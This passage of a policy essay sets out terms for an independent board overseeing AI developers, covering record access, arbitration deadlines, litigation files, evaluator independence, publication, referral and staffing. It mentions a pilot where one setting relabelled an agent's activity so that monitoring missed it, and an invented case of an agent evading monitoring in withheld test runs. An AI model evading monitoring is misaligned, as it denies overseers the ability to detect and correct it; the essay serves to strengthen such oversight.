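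The board would need access to more than documents. In METR's three-week pilot at Anthropic, the evaluator found that changing one setting relabelled an AI agent's activity so that the company's monitoring missed it entirely. Reading the monitoring policy alone would probably not have revealed this. A fixed list of records would also go out of date quickly, but a short one is useful as a minimum. It could include test results from every run, incident reports, and a random sample of agent transcripts drawn by the board.

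The charter also needs deadlines, because the Public Oversight Board waited six months for documents that never came. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators record each request and its purpose. A company that objects would have to offer an alternative, and if they could not agree, an independent arbitrator would make a binding decision. European law gives large online platforms a similar right to offer researchers alternative data. Ten working days for the company to respond and ten more for the arbitrator to decide would be demanding but possible, especially if reviewers read sensitive files at the company's offices instead of waiting for its lawyers to prepare copies.

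An arbitrator's ruling on access would not give the board line authority. The developer would have agreed to arbitration by contract, and the board still could not tell the company what to do with its models.

If evaluators never receive a file, they should be able to report that they had insufficient evidence. Kalkar and colleagues want this to be a formal result alongside pass and fail, so that a company cannot get a good report by withholding damaging evidence. This clause may be the most valuable because it works without the company's co-operation. The term sheet gives its body no right to records, but it applies the same idea to the body's questions by listing who has failed to answer them.

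### Files that are part of a lawsuit

If AI developers could withhold files that were in litigation, as Arthur Andersen did with its Enron audits, the most serious incidents would be the most likely to escape review, because they attract the most lawsuits and investigations.

Opening the files creates a legal risk for the company. Charnock and colleagues point out that documents such as incident reports may become open to legal demands once a developer has shared them. A contract can require evaluators to warn the company about a subpoena and to ask the court for confidential treatment, but only a statute could reliably guarantee that the court will agree.

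Until there is one, the charter could let evaluators read disputed files on the company's premises but forbid copies. This would leave fewer documents for a court to demand, though a judge might still question the evaluators who had read the files. If the company refused even this, the evaluators would have to name the excluded incident in their public report and withhold a clean conclusion. The term sheet does not deal with litigation, and the body it describes would have little need to, since it would not read case files.

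### Who is the client?

Under the September accord, each developer hires its own external auditor. Kalkar and colleagues compare this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that disliked one agency's rating could go to another. They propose that a fund administrator choose the evaluator and pay for completed stages of work, whatever the result. A company could object to an evaluator that had a conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but could not choose the replacement. Evaluators could not sell the company advice on fixing the problems they found.

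AI developers have no review programme of their own yet, so a new board could hire evaluators without taking the role of client away from anyone, which the Public Oversight Board would have had to do. But a board that hired the evaluators would have a reason to defend their work. Kalkar and colleagues avoid this by having separate bodies approve evaluators, pay them, certify individuals, set standards and settle disputes. That is a lot of bodies for six developers. A small board could reasonably choose and supervise the evaluators itself, provided that the arbitrator was separate and somebody else occasionally repeated an evaluation to check it.

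Another risk is that evaluators who spend years in a company's offices may come to think like its employees. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them and making them wait before they take a job with a developer. Both measures are standard in bank supervision, but they will be difficult here because so few people can do the work.

### What can the board publish without consent?

Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed public report at least every quarter, with the evaluator controlling the text. The company could correct errors and remove sensitive material, but it could not remove findings just because they looked bad, and the evaluator would state whether the removals affected the conclusions. Charnock and colleagues also discuss an exit clause that would let a company block publication as long as the public learned the purpose and dates of the review. This clause might persuade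 a nervous developer to join, but it would also let the company withhold the worst findings.

Dario Amodei's list of what a company may remove includes commercially sensitive information, an exception that could cover almost anything about a model's abilities or how quickly it is improving. The board should therefore read what a company has removed and publish its view of whether the removal was justified. A company that disagreed could have its reply printed in the same report.

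The term sheet would give the body strong publication rights. The body would publish every answer as received, together with its judgement. The organisation would see the judgement before publication but could only add a response, which the body would print unchanged. These terms are easy to grant to a body that holds no confidential information, but a board with access to unreleased models would have to accept more restrictions.

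### When must findings go to a public authority?

If the charter let the board decide when to refer findings to the government, companies would press it not to, and it would find reasons to wait. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the Swiss financial regulator, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years but still had not used its strongest power when the bank collapsed in 2023. They propose that a supervisor record its decisions not to act and that somebody review them.

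Automatic triggers would go further. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as an attack that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. That threshold might suit an order to stop a release, but it is too high for a referral, which only passes on information. Better triggers would be a company defying the arbitrator, making a false statement to the board, or leaving a serious weakness unfixed after an agreed period.

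The charter should also name who receives referrals. CAISI is the natural choice for a technical finding, and the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general for a false public claim. Mandatory referral will make some employees less frank with evaluators, but narrow triggers would limit this. The term sheet promises emergency statements after an incident or a stop, but it has no referral clause.

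### What does leaving cost?

If the developers set up a self-regulatory body, the charter could require it to answer, within, say, 30 days, any recommendation to expel a member and to give its reasons. Rosenbacke and colleagues hope that investors, insurers and cloud providers will make supervision a condition of doing business with a developer.

No charter can compel membership, but it can make leaving harder. It could require six months' notice, keep past contributions in the fund, and leave records from the membership period open for another year. The board would also announce the departure and list any requests the company had not answered. These terms guard against a company timing its resignation to escape a finding. If they are too harsh, companies won't join, so a shorter notice period might be a sensible concession.

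Companies will also hesitate to accept strict terms before their competitors do. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that, as in some treaties, the binding clauses take effect only after a set number of developers have signed. If there are six candidate developers, four signatures might be enough.

### What if a developer obstructs the board?

In his letter of January 2002, Bowsher invoked Section IX of the Public Oversight Board's charter, which let the Board dissolve itself. Dissolution ended its oversight of about 1,200 firms, although only a few had delayed the documents it wanted. An AI board needs smaller steps. It could complain to a named executive, then to the directors' safety committee, then go to the arbitrator, publish a notice, and finally suspend its work at that company while continuing at the others. Each step should have a date, so that escalating does not depend on the board's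 courage each time.

The term sheet's final clause dissolves the body if no developer or fund has taken part after two years. The Press Recognition Panel would have benefited from a similar clause. But a single small fund would be enough to keep the body open. A rule that closed the board when fewer than half of the leading developers belonged would make it harder for the others to use its name.

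### How many people would it need?

The Public Oversight Board's final report gives the staff time the Board spent on three reviews of large audit firms in 2001. The table applies those figures to six AI developers, assuming one person works 1,800 hours a year.

| Audit review used as the guide | Hours per review | One review a year of each developer | Four reviews a year of each developer |
|---|---|---|---|
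| Arthur Andersen | 700 | 4,200 hours, or 2.3 people | 16,800 hours, or 9.3 people |
| Ernst & Young | 400 | 2,400 hours, or 1.3 people | 9,600 hours, or 5.3 people |
| McGladrey & Pullen | 300 | 1,800 hours, or 1 person | 7,200 hours, or 4 people |

The Andersen figure is high because Enron's collapse extended the review. But all three figures cover only the time spent watching another firm's reviewers, who did most of the inspecting. An AI board that used outside evaluators would also have to pay for their hours.

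AI reviews could easily take longer. Evaluators must design many of their tests, learn each company's private systems and pass security checks before they start. Leading laboratories release a model about every two months, according to Kalkar and colleagues, so even quarterly reviews would miss some releases. The pilots so far took far fewer hours than an audit review. METR's three weeks at Anthropic come to about 120 hours for one person, and the three investigators at OpenAI spent at most about 144 hours on site if they worked eight-hour days. But the Anthropic pilot covered only some monitoring systems, and the OpenAI visit covered one incident.

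A permanent team would also save work, because it would not have to relearn the same systems each quarter and could focus later reviews on what had changed. AI agents can help read transcripts, although they are unreliable.

Charnock and colleagues think evaluators should be present all the time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Two at each of six developers would make 12 people, somewhat more than the highest figure in the table. If each cost $500,000 a year with overheads, which is a guess, the total would be $6 million, or $1 million per developer. Companies that spend billions on computing could easily afford that, so a refusal to pay would almost certainly be about control. Recruiting the evaluators would be harder than funding them. Kalkar and colleagues describe a small pool of qualified evaluators that overlaps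 heavily with the developers' own staff and contractors.

### An invented case of a missing file

In this invented case, a developer tests whether a new AI agent tries to evade the company's monitoring. Its safety report describes 2,000 test runs, in which the agent evaded monitoring three times, or 0.15 per cent. A member of the board's staff notices that 600 run numbers are missing. Those runs are in a separate file. They used a more realistic setting, and the agent evaded monitoring 30 times, or 5 per cent. Over all 2,600 runs the rate is about 1.3 per cent, more than eight times the published figure. The company believes that a fault in the test spoiled the 600 runs, and it may be right. A customer is already suing over an earlier version of the agent.

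The same request could arrive under either of two charters.

| Clause | Weak charter | Strong charter |
|---|---|---|
| Access | "Reasonable" access, with no deadline | Same access as the company's risk staff, within ten working days |
| Disputes | Talks in good faith | Binding ruling within ten more working days |
| Lawsuits | Files closed | Files open on site, without copies |
| Evaluator | The company hires and pays | The board chooses and a pooled fund pays |
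| Publication | Only with the company's consent | Without consent, apart from narrow redactions |
| Referral | None | Automatic if the company defies a ruling |

Under the weak charter, the company's lawyers take six weeks to reply that the lawsuit covers the file. The evaluator, whom the company hired, correctly reports that the material it received supports the company's safety claims. The board's staff want to publish the gap in the numbering, but the log is confidential and the company will not consent. The company releases the agent in the third month. The board can mention an outstanding request in its annual report, or resign, but it cannot tell anyone about the 600 runs.

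Most of these weak terms have close precedents in peer review, the September accord or METR's agreement with OpenAI.

Under the strong charter, the company objects on the tenth working day, citing trade secrets and the lawsuit, and offers a summary written by its own staff. Two weeks later, the arbitrator rules that the evaluators may read the transcripts at the company's offices. If the company complies, the evaluators can judge whether the test was faulty. If they agree that it was, the public report gives both rates and the reason for discounting one of them, and the company loses very little.

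If the company refuses, the board announces the next day that the company has withheld 600 test runs in defiance of a ruling. The evaluators report insufficient evidence, the matter goes to the public authority named in the charter, and the board asks a court to enforce the ruling. The company can still release the agent while the court decides, because nobody has the power to stop it. But customers and insurers will learn of the missing runs about a month after the board's request, before they sign anything.

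Both charters fail if the company omits a file without leaving a gap in the numbering, because nobody would know to ask for it. The board would then depend on an employee to mention the file, so the access clause should give the board the right to interview staff in private, and the charter should protect those who speak.
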